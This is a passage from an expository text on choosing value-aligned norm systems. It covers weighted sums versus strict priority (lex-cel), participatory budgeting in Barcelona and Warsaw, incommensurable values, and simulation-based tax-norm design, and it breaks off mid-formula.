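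The result for Albania also turns disapproval into a ban. The survey asked whether divorce can be justified, and someone who thinks it can't may still oppose making it illegal. The candidate norms also apply when divorce is "justified", so the selected norm, read literally, prohibits justified divorces.

A designer who doesn't want the right to divorce to depend on average opinion can remove the prohibition on divorce from the candidate norms. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* supports a similar approach, in which norms are constraints on what is acceptable and values are goals to pursue within those constraints.

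### Combining values with votes in participatory budgets

In their study of participatory budgeting, Serramia and colleagues select proposals instead of norms, and try to satisfy both the residents' votes and the government's values. They avoid adding the two together because a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three sets of proposals achieve these shares of the highest possible votes and value score:

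| Set | Votes | Value score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No choice of weights gives B the highest weighted sum, because A or C always scores at least 0.75. The same can happen with two moral values, so a designer who tries many weights may never find the most balanced norm system.

Serramia and colleagues instead find all the affordable sets that no other set beats on one measure without losing on the other. They then choose from these with one of two rules. The Nash rule picks the set with the highest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the set that comes closest to achieving equal shares of the two maximums. In the Barcelona district of Sants, the results were:

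| Selection | Share of highest possible votes | Share of highest possible value score |
|---|---|---|
| What the city funded | 60.4% | 24% |
| Most votes | 100% | 86.6% |
| Nash rule | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| Highest value score | 85.9% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the affordable set with the most votes, without considering values. This raises the value score from 24% to 86.6%, because it replaces the expensive sports ground with many cheaper proposals. Adding values through the Nash rule raises the score by only another four percentage points. It replaces a traffic-calmed "superblock" with a plan to pedestrianise a street, which lowers the vote total by 378. A council might have trouble explaining the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's choice to residents, because it drops the park improvement, the most popular proposal in the district,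 and funds a street renovation that received 518 votes.

Across Barcelona's ten districts, the Nash rule averaged 98.3% of the possible votes and 96.6% of the possible value score. In Warsaw, the averages were 97.3% and 96.5%. Values made more difference in Warsaw's city-wide budget, where the set with the most votes had 81.8% of the possible value score and the set with the highest value score had 71.9% of the possible votes. Both rules achieved at least 95.1% on each measure.

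The value score ignores a proposal's size, so it favours small ones. In Sants, pedestrianising a street for €200,000 and redeveloping a square for €1.3 million both score 0.195, because both serve social welfare. Splitting the square's redevelopment into two projects would double its score. Serramia and colleagues recognise that splitting can change the score, and assume that residents have already combined proposals wherever this makes sense.

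The weights are also a questionable measure of the government's values. Healthcare has a lower weight than sport because Barcelona spent €23.8 million on healthcare and €28 million on sport. But the regional government of Catalonia pays for most public healthcare, so this difference is weak evidence of the city's priorities.

Serramia and colleagues inferred the values from government spending and didn't ask non-participants what they wanted, so the high scores measure agreement with the city's spending, not with residents who didn't vote. But Abia and colleagues later described the study as showing that such a budget could largely satisfy both participants and non-participants.

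## Selecting norms from a ranking of values without weights

An official drawing up border rules may know only that free movement matters more than safety and which rules serve which value. Choosing rules by a weighted sum also requires numbers, and *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* argues that converting rankings into numbers can introduce errors and bias.

The paper illustrates the problem with seven candidate norms for an airport border. One permits free passage. The other six all conflict with it, and each requires an identity card, a passport, a security check, or a customs form (for everyone, for foreigners only or for locals only). If free movement ranks first, the 2018 rule with increments of 1 gives it a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Three safety norms together then score 3 and free passage scores 2, so travellers face three checks even though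 the society ranks free movement first.

The paper's alternative needs only a ranking of the values, with ties allowed, and a list of the values each norm serves. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other choices, such as which students should get scholarships. The dominant set selection problem is to find a feasible set of elements that no other feasible set dominates. Its inputs are a list of elements, the features each one has, a ranking of the features, and a test of which sets are feasible. When the elements are norms, the features are values and the feasible sets are the sound norm systems.

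### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norms

The method first ranks single norms with lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence. Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti introduced lex-cel in social choice theory in 2019, to rank individuals from a ranking of groups. Suppose we know which teams are best and want to know which players are best. Lex-cel counts how many of the top-ranked teams each player belongs to. If two players have the same count, it compares their counts among the teams in the next rank, and so on. Bernardi and her co-authors proved that only lex-cel has all of these properties:

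- Players' names make no difference.
- The order of two players depends only on the ranks of teams that include exactly one of them, whoever their teammates are.
- If two players tie and a team with only one of them moves up, that player moves ahead.
- Once one player is ahead, reordering the lowest-ranked teams changes nothing.

*A Qualitative Approach* treats each value as a team made up of the norms that serve it. This can fail if exactly the same norms serve the highest and lowest values, because one team would then have to be both first and last. Serramia and colleagues avoid this by counting values directly. Let $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_k$ be the tiers of values from most to least important, and let $f(n)$ be the values that norm $n$ serves. The norm's profile is

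$$\mu(n) = \bigl(|f(n) \cap \Psi_1|, \dots, |f(n) \cap \Psi_k|\bigr)$$

To compare two norms, find the first position where their profiles differ. The norm with the larger number there ranks higher.

Suppose a town is choosing rules for the street outside a school. It ranks safety first, clean air and freedom joint second, and convenience third.

| Norm | Values served | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit cars at school times | Safety, clean air | (1, 1, 0) |
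| Oblige drivers to keep to 30 km/h | Safety | (1, 0, 0) |
| Permit residents to drive in at any time | Freedom, convenience | (0, 1, 1) |
| Permit vans to unload in the evening | Convenience | (0, 0, 1) |

The norms are already ranked. The car ban and the speed limit tie on safety, but the ban ranks higher because it also serves clean air. The ban conflicts with the permission for residents.

### From a ranking of norms to a ranking of sets

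The next step is anti-lex-cel, which ranks sets of norms. Let $\Xi_1, \dots, \Xi_r$ be the classes of equally ranked norms, from best to worst. Each set $S$ has the profile

$$\eta(S) = \bigl(|S \cap \Xi_1|, \dots, |S \cap \Xi_r|\bigr)$$

and the method compares these profiles in the same way as before. No two norms tie in the school example, so each class contains one norm. The best sets are:

| Set | Profile | Sound? |
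|---|---|---|
| All four norms | (1, 1, 1, 1) | No |
| Car ban, speed limit, residents' permission | (1, 1, 1, 0) | No |
| Car ban, speed limit, evening unloading | (1, 1, 0, 1) | Yes |

The town therefore enacts the ban, the speed limit and the permission to unload. If the ban conflicted with the other three norms, the town would enact the ban alone, because (1, 0, 0, 0) ranks above (0, 1, 1, 1).

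Dominance means that one better norm outweighs any number of worse ones. To compare two sets, we list the norms in each from best to worst. At the first position where the ranks differ, the set with the better norm dominates. If the ranks match until one list ends, the longer set dominates.

Serramia and colleagues prove that anti-lex-cel is the only way of ranking sets that meets four conditions:

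- If one norm ranks above another, the set containing only the first ranks above the set containing only the second.
- Norms' names make no difference.
- If one set is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better.
- If one set is better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that are worse than everything in the first set.

The published proof applies the last condition to sets it doesn't cover, but adding the norms in a different order repairs it.

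Anyone who rejects the method's choices must therefore reject at least one of these conditions, and two of them are open to dispute. The third implies that more norms are always better, so the method never recommends enacting fewer to spare people the burden. The last condition separates the method from a weighted sum. Serramia Amoros wants a single excellent norm to be preferred to any number of mediocre ones, which is easier to accept for a right to life than for a value that ranks only slightly above the next. Serramia and colleagues also say that whether dominance is suitable depends heavily on the context.

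### Writing strict priority as an integer program

Seven norms form 127 non-empty sets and 30 norms form more than a billion, so listing every set soon becomes impractical. The same integer program as before can find the best one, if each norm's coefficient is one more than the total of all the norms ranked below it. For a norm in class $i$, the coefficient is

$$c_i = 1 + \sum_{j>i} |\Xi_j|\, c_j = \prod_{j>i} \bigl(|\Xi_j| + 1\bigr)$$

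with $c_r = 1$ for the lowest class. In the school example, the program maximises $8x_1 + 4x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ subject to $x_1 + x_3 \le 1$. The answer is the set found above, with a total of 13.

To prove that the program and the ranking always agree, suppose set $S$ ranks above set $T$. Then, for some class $i$, the sets have equally many norms in every higher class, and $S$ has at least one more norm in class $i$. That gives $S$ a lead of at least $c_i$. The lower classes can reduce this lead by at most $c_i - 1$, even if $T$ contains every norm in them and $S$ contains none. So $S$ has the higher total. Sets with the same profile have the same total.

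These coefficients encode only an order and don't measure how much any value matters. Adding a new candidate norm at the bottom of the ranking doubles the coefficients of all the others.

The coefficients also grow quickly. With $n$ norms in strict order, the largest is $2^{n-1}$. Ties slow the growth, and a short list of values creates many ties. Three strictly ranked values allow only seven profiles for norms that serve at least one of them. If 500 norms are spread evenly over these profiles, the largest coefficient is still more than 140 billion. With 5,000 norms, it is about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$. Standard floating-point arithmetic can't represent every whole number beyond about $9 \times 10^{15}$.

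Besides causing rounding errors, large coefficients can make a solver stop too early. Commercial solvers usually stop by default when they are within 0.01% of the best possible total. With 15 norms in strict order, the coefficients add up to 32,767, and 0.01% of that is about 3. The solver could therefore leave out the two lowest norms and still report success. A designer can set the tolerance to zero, or avoid large coefficients by solving one class at a time, maximising the number of norms from the top class and fixing that number before moving on to the next class.

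Serramia and colleagues published code for the program but no running times. Serramia Amoros measured solving times for up to 5,000 norms, but those programs used ordinary value scores, so the times don't show how well a solver handles coefficients of this size.

### Adding grades and harms

The 2021 method can't record that a norm harms a value, or that it serves one value more than another norm does. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, add both with multi-criteria lex-cel. The decision maker labels each norm's effect on each value, for instance as strong service, mild service, neutral, mild harm or strong harm. For each tier $\Psi$ and strength $s$, the method then calculates the norm's net alignment:

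$$na(n, \Psi, s) = \#\{\text{values in } \Psi \text{ served with strength } s\} - \#\{\text{values in } \Psi \text{ harmed with strength } s\}$$

A norm's profile lists these numbers for the top tier, from the strongest effects to the weakest, then for the next tier, and so on. The method compares profiles as before. It also ranks an imaginary norm that has no effect on any value and discards every real norm that doesn't rank above it. Anti-lex-cel and the integer program then select from the remaining norms.

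The paper's example is a hospital that ranks the right to life above austerity, meaning low spending:

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everybody | Strong service | Strong harm | (1, 0), (−1, 0) |
| Admit the young | Mild service | Mild harm | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| Imaginary neutral norm | Neutral | Neutral | (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| Refuse the elderly | Strong harm | Strong service | (−1, 0), (1, 0) |
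| Refuse everybody | Strong harm | Strong service | (−1, 0), (1, 0) |

Both refusals rank below the neutral norm, so the method discards them. Admitting everybody makes admitting the young redundant, and the hospital admits everybody. (The integer program printed in the 2023 paper omits the constraint against this redundancy, so it would select both norms. The 2021 version includes it.)

The 2021 method gives a bad answer here. It records only that both admission norms serve the right to life and both refusal norms serve austerity. The norms for admitting the young and refusing the elderly don't conflict, so the method selects both, and the hospital turns elderly patients away.

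The paper also reports that a weighted sum would admit only the young, but this depends on a doubtful promotion degree. In Serramia Amoros's version, the right to life has weight 2 and austerity has weight 1. Admitting everybody has promotion degrees of 1 for the right to life and −1 for austerity, so it scores 1. Admitting only the young has degrees of 0.7 and −0.2, so it scores 1.2. If the 0.7 were below 0.6, admitting everybody would win. The 0.7 seems high, since the low cost is explained by how few patients are young.

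Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to ten Barcelona budget proposals, with €2.5 million to spend. They suppose residents rank green spaces first and sport last. Funding proposals in order of votes would cover only a park improvement and the renovation of a sports ground. Multi-criteria lex-cel funds eight proposals, leaving out the sports ground and a €1.1 million bike lane. Each proposal belongs to only one of the ranked areas, so here the method sorts proposals by area and funds as many as it can from each in turn.

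Serramia and colleagues prove that multi-criteria lex-cel satisfies a graded version of dominance and includes lex-cel as a special case. They haven't yet found a set of conditions that only this method meets.

### Small benefits, large harms

Strict priority can justify a norm that does a little good and a lot of damage. Suppose a hospital ranks safety above privacy, and a candidate norm requires staff to film every patient's room. The norm serves safety mildly and harms privacy strongly, so its profile is (0, 1), (−1, 0). This profile is above neutral, so the hospital enacts the norm unless a better norm conflicts with it. The norm also ranks above any conflicting norm that strongly protects privacy without affecting safety.

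The same strictness applies to grades within a tier. If five values tie, a norm that strongly serves one and mildly harms the other four ranks above a norm that mildly serves all five. But opposite effects of equal strength cancel out. If freedom and clean air tie, a norm that strongly serves freedom and strongly harms clean air ranks the same as a norm that affects neither.

A less obvious problem is that dominance gives priority to better *norms* rather than to better values. Suppose the car ban conflicts with a hundred other norms that each serve only safety. The ban serves both safety and clean air, so it ranks above each of them and wins. Clean air, a second-tier value, has then outweighed 99 additional norms for safety, the town's top value. Adding up the profiles of all the norms in each set before comparing the sets would give the opposite result, since the hundred norms would win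 on safety by 100 to 1. This alternative respects the order of the values, but it favors a set simply for having more norms that serve top-tier values.

The method also evaluates each norm separately. Serramia and colleagues note that it can't handle a feature of a whole set, such as gender balance in a team. For norms, this means it can't account for a fine being useless without inspections.

### Ties and tiers

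When values tie, the method often has several equally good answers. Serramia and colleagues use an airport with four norms: permit free crossing, prohibit baggage scans, require passports, and require baggage scans. The first two serve free movement and the others serve safety. The method selects free crossing and the ban on scans if free movement ranks first, or the passport and scan requirements if safety does. If the values tie, any sound pair is equally good, including free crossing with baggage scans, and the solver returns whichever it finds.

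Ties between norms can hide differences that matter. In the seven-norm airport example with safety ranked first, *A Qualitative Approach* lists two best answers. Both require a security check and a customs form from everyone, and each adds either an identity card or a passport. The paper's own constraints give six best answers, because requiring the form only from foreigners or only from locals ranks equal to requiring it from everyone. The method therefore ranks singling out foreigners equal to treating all travellers alike. Adding equality to the list of values would help, but the designer would have to think of it.

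How the decision maker divides values into tiers can matter more than anything else they supply. Suppose one norm serves safety and a conflicting norm serves freedom and clean air. The first norm wins if safety is alone in the top tier, but the second wins by two to one if all three values share a tier. Splitting a value can also change the result, as it can in a weighted sum. If security and freedom share a tier and the designer splits security into personal and societal security, a norm serving both halves beats one serving freedom by two to one.

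Small errors in the ranking can therefore have large effects. For example, religiosity and permissiveness were effectively tied in one consensus for 34 European countries, at 0.504 to 0.496. With those numbers as weights, the two values would count almost equally, but with only their ranking, the smallest gain for religiosity would override any harm to permissiveness. A designer who uses this method should put two values in separate tiers only if people would still put the higher one first when very little of it was at stake.

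## Handling values that cannot be measured against each other

Weighted sums and strict priority can settle almost any conflict between values, which is a fault if some of those conflicts have no right answer. Boot (2017) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's worry that when two policies serve different kinds of good, no scale seems to show which contributes more. Candidate norms often raise this problem. In the litter game, the duties to bin litter are better for civility, permission to kick it aside is better for timeliness, and nobody has a unit that measures both.

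Values can sometimes be compared even when no common unit measures them. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly adds more. A norm that kept every street clean and took one second of each person's day would be better than no norm, however we weighed cleanliness against time. Comparison is difficult when each option is much better in one way and neither seems better overall.

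### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good, but then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar reasoning about preferences back to the 1950s. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument. A town deciding whether to close a park at night could go through the same steps:

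1. Closing the park, which is safer, is neither better nor worse than keeping it open, which leaves people freer.
2. An open park with one extra lamp is better than an open park without it.
3. The open park with the extra lamp still isn't better than a closed park.
4. If the open and closed parks were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the lamp would settle the matter. It doesn't, so they aren't equally good.

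The two options are therefore incomparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good. No single set of weights can reproduce these judgements, because if the open and closed parks had the same total, adding the lamp would put the open park ahead. Strict priority can't reproduce them either, because it ranks any two options that differ on some value.

Designers can also use this argument to test whether an official values two options equally. When the official has no preference between them, the designer can improve one slightly and ask again. If the official still has no preference, the official didn't value the original options equally, and giving them equal scores would misrepresent the official's view.

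### Whether one option must be at least as good

A critic can reply that one option is better and we just don't know which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both knows everything relevant to which tastes better to them, yet may find neither better, even after a small improvement to the tea. But the critic can accept this about drinks and deny it about policies, because people often don't know what a policy's consequences will be.

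Chang therefore adds a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular case. Suppose one extra dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than a musical one into better. As the lawyer's salary rises gradually from a level where the legal career is clearly worse to one where it is clearly better, there must be a point where it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that point, because fifty cents less would then make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn it from worse into better.

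John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks the real explanation is vagueness. Just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that the open park is better. Broome argues that this rules out incomparability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model that allows both.

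Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, reject incomparability on linguistic grounds. They argue that every comparative, including "better", follows the same rule: of any two things it applies to, one is at least as good, tall or heavy as the other. Some of their arguments assume that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to those in *In defense of value incomparability*. Even if the rule holds, it wouldn't help the town much, because it implies that one version of the park is at least as good as the other without indicating which.

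Chang thinks the two options may be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing them besides better, worse and equal. Chang's argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to an imaginary hack named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. If it can't, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, even though neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and they aren't equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one could "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains from a heap one at a time.

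Designers don't have to settle this dispute, but it affects what they should do next. If the town just doesn't know which option is better, it should find out what closing the park would do to crime. If "better" is vague here, more facts won't help, and the town can only decide where to draw the line. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks the town can commit to one and so give itself a reason to stick with it. The economist Amartya Sen has a less demanding standard, under which a choice is justified if no alternative is better.

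### Three answers from one ranking

The litter game shows how much a ranking can leave open. Let $w$ be civility's weight divided by timeliness's. Each norm system's score is then its promotion degree for civility times $w$, plus its degree for timeliness:

| Norm system | Civility | Timeliness | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit kicking litter aside | −1 | 1 | $1 - w$ | $w$ is below 1 |
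| No norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ is between 1 and 1.25 |
| Oblige agents to bin litter in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | $0.4w - 0.5$ | $w$ is between 1.25 and 5 |
| Oblige agents to bin all visible litter | 0.5 | −1 | $0.5w - 1$ | $w$ is above 5 |

Each cut-off is the loss in timeliness divided by the gain in civility. Replacing no norm with the narrower duty gains 0.4 of civility and loses 0.5 of timeliness, which is worthwhile if civility counts at least 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as much as timeliness. Moving to the broader duty gains only another 0.1 of civility and loses another 0.5 of timeliness, so civility has to count at least five times as much. Ranking civility first means only that $w$ is above 1, which is consistent with either duty or with no norm.

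The choice therefore depends on how a method turns the ranking into numbers. The 2023 rule of Serramia and colleagues makes $w$ equal to 2 and selects the narrower duty. But if the society also has two values that litter doesn't affect, ranked between civility and timeliness, the same rule gives civility a weight of 8 and timeliness a weight of 1. It then selects the broader duty, even though nobody's views about litter have changed.

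The widths of the ranges don't help to choose between the answers, because they depend on how the weight is expressed. As a ratio, $w$ ranges from 5 to infinity for the broader duty, which makes that duty look like the safest choice. As a share of the total weight, civility ranges from 56% to 83% for the narrower duty and from 83% to 100% for the broader one, so the narrower duty has the wider range.

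### For and against strict priority

Strict priority selects the broader duty because 0.5 for civility is more than 0.4. It requires only a ranking of the values and comparisons within each one, not an exchange rate between civility and timeliness. It also prevents a society from giving up something vital for enough conveniences.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended giving strict priority to basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. He argued that a society that has reached reasonably favourable conditions shouldn't trade those liberties for economic gains. He also saw that a society must be able to fully achieve its first priority, or the lower priorities will never count. A society can grant everyone freedom of conscience and then turn to other matters, but it can always become a little more civil, so giving civility strict priority could take up any amount of its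 time.

Giving one value strict priority over another makes a very strong claim about how they compare. It means that any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second, a relation the philosopher James Griffin calls "trumping". If civility had strict priority over timeliness, a norm with degrees of 0.501 for civility and −1 for timeliness would beat one with 0.5 and 1. People sometimes see strict priority as a way to respect incommensurable values, but it treats the exchange rate between them as infinite instead of leaving it unstated.

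Raz illustrates this distinction with someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what it takes to be a companion. But Raz denies that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everyone who chose money would be acting against reason. Similarly, if residents refuse to put a price on privacy, a designer shouldn't conclude that they want privacy to always take priority.

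The outcome also depends on how finely a method grades the norms. If the decision maker uses multi-criteria lex-cel's labels to rate both duties as mildly serving civility, the duties tie on civility, and the narrower one wins because it sacrifices less timeliness. If the method records only which values a norm serves, as the 2021 version did, the two duties tie completely. Coarse labels stop tiny differences in civility from deciding the outcome, but someone still has to set the boundaries between labels.

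Voting theory offers another way to look at strict priority, by treating each value as a voter who ranks the norm systems. Civility ranks the broader duty first, then the narrower duty, then no norm, and permission to kick last. Timeliness ranks them in reverse. Under strict priority, the result always follows civility's ranking, and timeliness only breaks ties. This is a serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns in a fixed order and each decides only what the earlier ones left open.

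Arrow's theorem, applied to values instead of people, explains why it is hard to do better. Any method that produces a complete ranking from these ballots alone, and meets the theorem's other conditions, has a dictator, meaning one value whose preferences always prevail. Giving points for positions on each ballot would avoid this, because the order of two options could then depend on how the ballots rank the other options. But in the litter game, all four options would get the same number of points.

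A dictatorship of one value isn't as bad as it sounds, because a value such as timeliness, unlike a person, can't be wronged by being denied a say. If the people affected want civility to always come first, strict priority gives them what they want. Otherwise, the designer can ask them for more than rankings, such as an exchange rate between values, or stop requiring a complete ranking of the options.

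### Leaving part of the choice open

Four methods allow for values that people can't fully rank or trade off. With civility ranked above timeliness, they give these answers in the litter game:

| Method | What the decision maker supplies | Answer | Who makes the remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial order with random weights | A ranking that may have gaps | No norm (12.5% of the time), the narrower duty (75%) or the broader duty (12.5%) | Chance |
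| Threshold | A minimum for civility | The narrower duty if the minimum is 0.3, the broader duty if it is 0.45 | Whoever sets the minimum |
| List of undominated systems | Comparisons within each value | All four options | Whoever receives the list |
| List of systems that are best under some consistent weights | A ranking and promotion degrees | No norm, the narrower duty and the broader duty | Whoever receives the list |

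The percentages in the table are for the 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues, with random amounts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the authority gave only a partial order, leaving civility and timeliness unranked, the method would permit kicking in 50% of runs, enact nothing in 10%, choose the narrower duty in 30%, and choose the broader duty in 10%. An official who ran the program once would see a single "optimal" answer and no sign that another run might reverse it.

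In 2023, Serramia and colleagues required a full ranking with ties allowed, because partial orders would have forced them to make arbitrary assumptions about unrelated values. But a full ranking leaves the official to make those assumptions, by calling the values equal or putting one first. It would be more honest to leave the values unranked and report all four options. Partial orders suit the early stages of a decision, when there is still time to ask people about the missing comparisons.

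**Thresholds.** Griffin also describes a weaker relation than trumping, called discontinuity, in which *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. A designer can apply this by setting a minimum for civility and choosing, from the norms that meet it, the one that is best for timeliness. This works well when there is an independent reason for the minimum, such as a medical limit on air pollution. Without one, choosing a minimum of 0.3 over 0.45 is as arbitrary as choosing a weight, and the designer must reject a norm that barely misses the minimum, however good it is for everything else.

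Putting the threshold on differences instead, so that timeliness decides whenever two norms are close on civility, can make the ranking circular. Suppose another candidate norm obliges agents to bin litter in their way only if there is a bin nearby, with degrees of 0.2 for civility and −0.28 for timeliness. If the designer ignores differences in civility below 0.25, the narrower duty beats the broader one on timeliness, and the nearby-bin duty beats the narrower one on timeliness. But the broader duty beats the nearby-bin duty on civility, so every duty loses to another.

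**Undominated systems.** One norm system dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. A designer can discard the dominated systems and report the rest without ranking the values. In the litter game, none of the four options is dominated, since each gain in civility comes with some loss of timeliness.

Longer lists of candidates make this worse. Suppose twenty compatible norms each add 0.1 to civility and take 0.2 from timeliness. They form more than a million norm systems, and none dominates another. Maximizing a weighted sum instead selects all twenty norms if civility counts more than twice as much as timeliness, and none if it counts less. A list of undominated systems is most useful when there are few options and an elected body can explain its choice among them. When there are too many systems to list, evolutionary search can look for a sample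 of the undominated ones.

The definition of dominance also needs careful wording. Many writers say "not worse" where they should say "at least as good", and the philosopher Brian Hedden shows that this can make betterness go in circles when some options are on a par. For example, suppose two neighbours each find a pool and a library on a par, and a longer opening time improves either one without changing that:

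| Plan | First neighbour gets | Second neighbour gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool, open longer | Library |
| 2 | Pool | Pool, open longer |
| 3 | Library, open longer | Pool |
| 4 | Library | Library, open longer |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for the first neighbour and not worse for the second. By the same test, plan 2 beats plan 3, plan 3 beats plan 4, and plan 4 beats plan 1. A program that used "not worse" would therefore discard all four plans and return an empty list, while one that used "at least as good" would keep all four.

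**Systems that are best under some weights.** If people have ranked the values and accept trade-offs between them, a designer can use the ranking to shorten the list. Let $d_k$ be how much more system $A$ promotes the value in $k$-th place than system $B$ does. Then $A$ scores at least as high as $B$ under every set of weights that respects the ranking if

$$d_1 \ge 0, \quad d_1 + d_2 \ge 0, \quad \dots, \quad d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n \ge 0$$

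This works because the difference between their scores is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})(d_1 + \dots + d_k)$$

with $w_{n+1} = 0$, and the weights never increase from one value to the next. Compared with permission to kick, having no norm is better by 1 for civility and worse by 1 for timeliness. The running totals are 1 and 0, so the designer can discard the permission. Compared with the broader duty, the narrower one has running totals of −0.1 and 0.4, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

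A system can pass this test against every rival and still not be best under any weights. The nearby-bin duty, for example, beats having no norm only if $w$ is above 1.4, and it beats the narrower duty only if $w$ is below 1.1. A list of the systems that are best under some weights would omit it, although a society that wants a modest rule might like it. If the list is for people seeking a compromise, the designer should include such systems.

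Using many sets of weights can also reproduce the pattern in Raz's example. Suppose $w$ can range from 1.1 to 3, and a small change raises the narrower duty's degree for civility from 0.4 to 0.41. The improved duty beats the original under all those weights, but it still scores lower than having no norm when $w$ is 1.1. The designer has to compare the systems under one set of weights at a time, because the original duty's scores (−0.06 to 0.70) overlap with the improved duty's (about −0.05 to 0.73), and the ranges alone don't show that the improved duty is always better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity at all.

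The people who receive the list don't have to agree on an exact exchange rate. In the litter game, they can choose among the three remaining options by answering two questions. The first is whether the narrower duty's extra civility is worth the time it takes. If it is, the second is whether extending the duty from litter in one's way to all visible litter is worth as much time again. If a program must act immediately, somebody accountable should answer these questions in advance.

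A council that returns to its list every year could also swap the open park with the extra lamp for a closed park, which isn't worse, and later swap the closed park for an open one without the lamp, which isn't worse either. After these two permissible changes, it has lost a lamp and gained nothing. Broome thinks such a sequence can be rational if the council repudiates its earlier choice. The council can also avoid the loss by recording the options it has given up and never adopting an option that is worse than another it could still have.

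## Designing norms by simulating their effects

A tax law can't go on a list of candidates as a single norm, because every choice of rates makes a different law. Montes and Sierra therefore write norms with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and search for the numbers that make a simulated society score best. Their method, which they published in 2021 and extended in 2022, has five steps:

1. Describe the society's state, for example by listing everyone's wealth.
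2. Write the norms, leaving parameters such as tax rates open, and set a permitted range for each.
3. For each value, choose a measurable stand-in, which is a formula that scores any state from −1 to 1.
4. Simulate the society many times under one setting of the parameters, and average the scores of the final states.
5. Search for the setting with the highest average.

### The tax model

The example is the society described earlier, with 200 taxpayers, ten of them evaders. Everyone starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100 and belongs to one of five equal groups, from poorest to richest. In each round, people pay tax at their group's rate into a common fund. The authorities catch each evader with a probability of at most 50%, and a caught evader pays the tax plus a fine. The fund then earns 5%, and each group receives a fixed share of it, which its members split equally. The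 four norms have twelve parameters: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine.

The stand-in for equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. The stand-in for fairness is 2 × the proportion of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. One search maximised equality and another maximised fairness. A third maximised the product of the two scores, which was made negative if both scores were negative.

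There is no formula for the scores in terms of the parameters, so Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the simulated scores. It starts with 100 random parameter settings and runs 500 ten-round simulations of each. To choose a parent, it draws two settings at random and takes the better one. It blends the parameters of two parents to make new settings, and carries over the best five settings from the previous generation. The search stops when a setting scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

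The table shows the settings it found, with percentages listed from the poorest group to the richest. The last column comes from a fourth search, for the best compromise between the two values.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
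| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The fairness norms show what a simulation can add. Someone scoring each norm separately would probably rely on fines to punish evaders, but these norms have the lowest fine in the table. They work mainly by taxing the richest groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and paying the money to the middle group, which has few evaders.

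The exact numbers are less meaningful than they seem because the searches for equality and fairness could stop as soon as a setting passed 0.9. Other settings may score higher, and very different ones may score just as well.

### How much each norm contributes

Montes and Sierra measure each norm's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Suppose inspections alone raise a score by 0.2, fines alone leave it unchanged, and both together raise it by 0.8. If inspections are introduced first, they add 0.2 and fines add the other 0.6. If fines are introduced first, they add nothing and inspections add 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives inspections 0.5 and fines 0.3.

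For $n$ norms, the Shapley value of norm $i$ is

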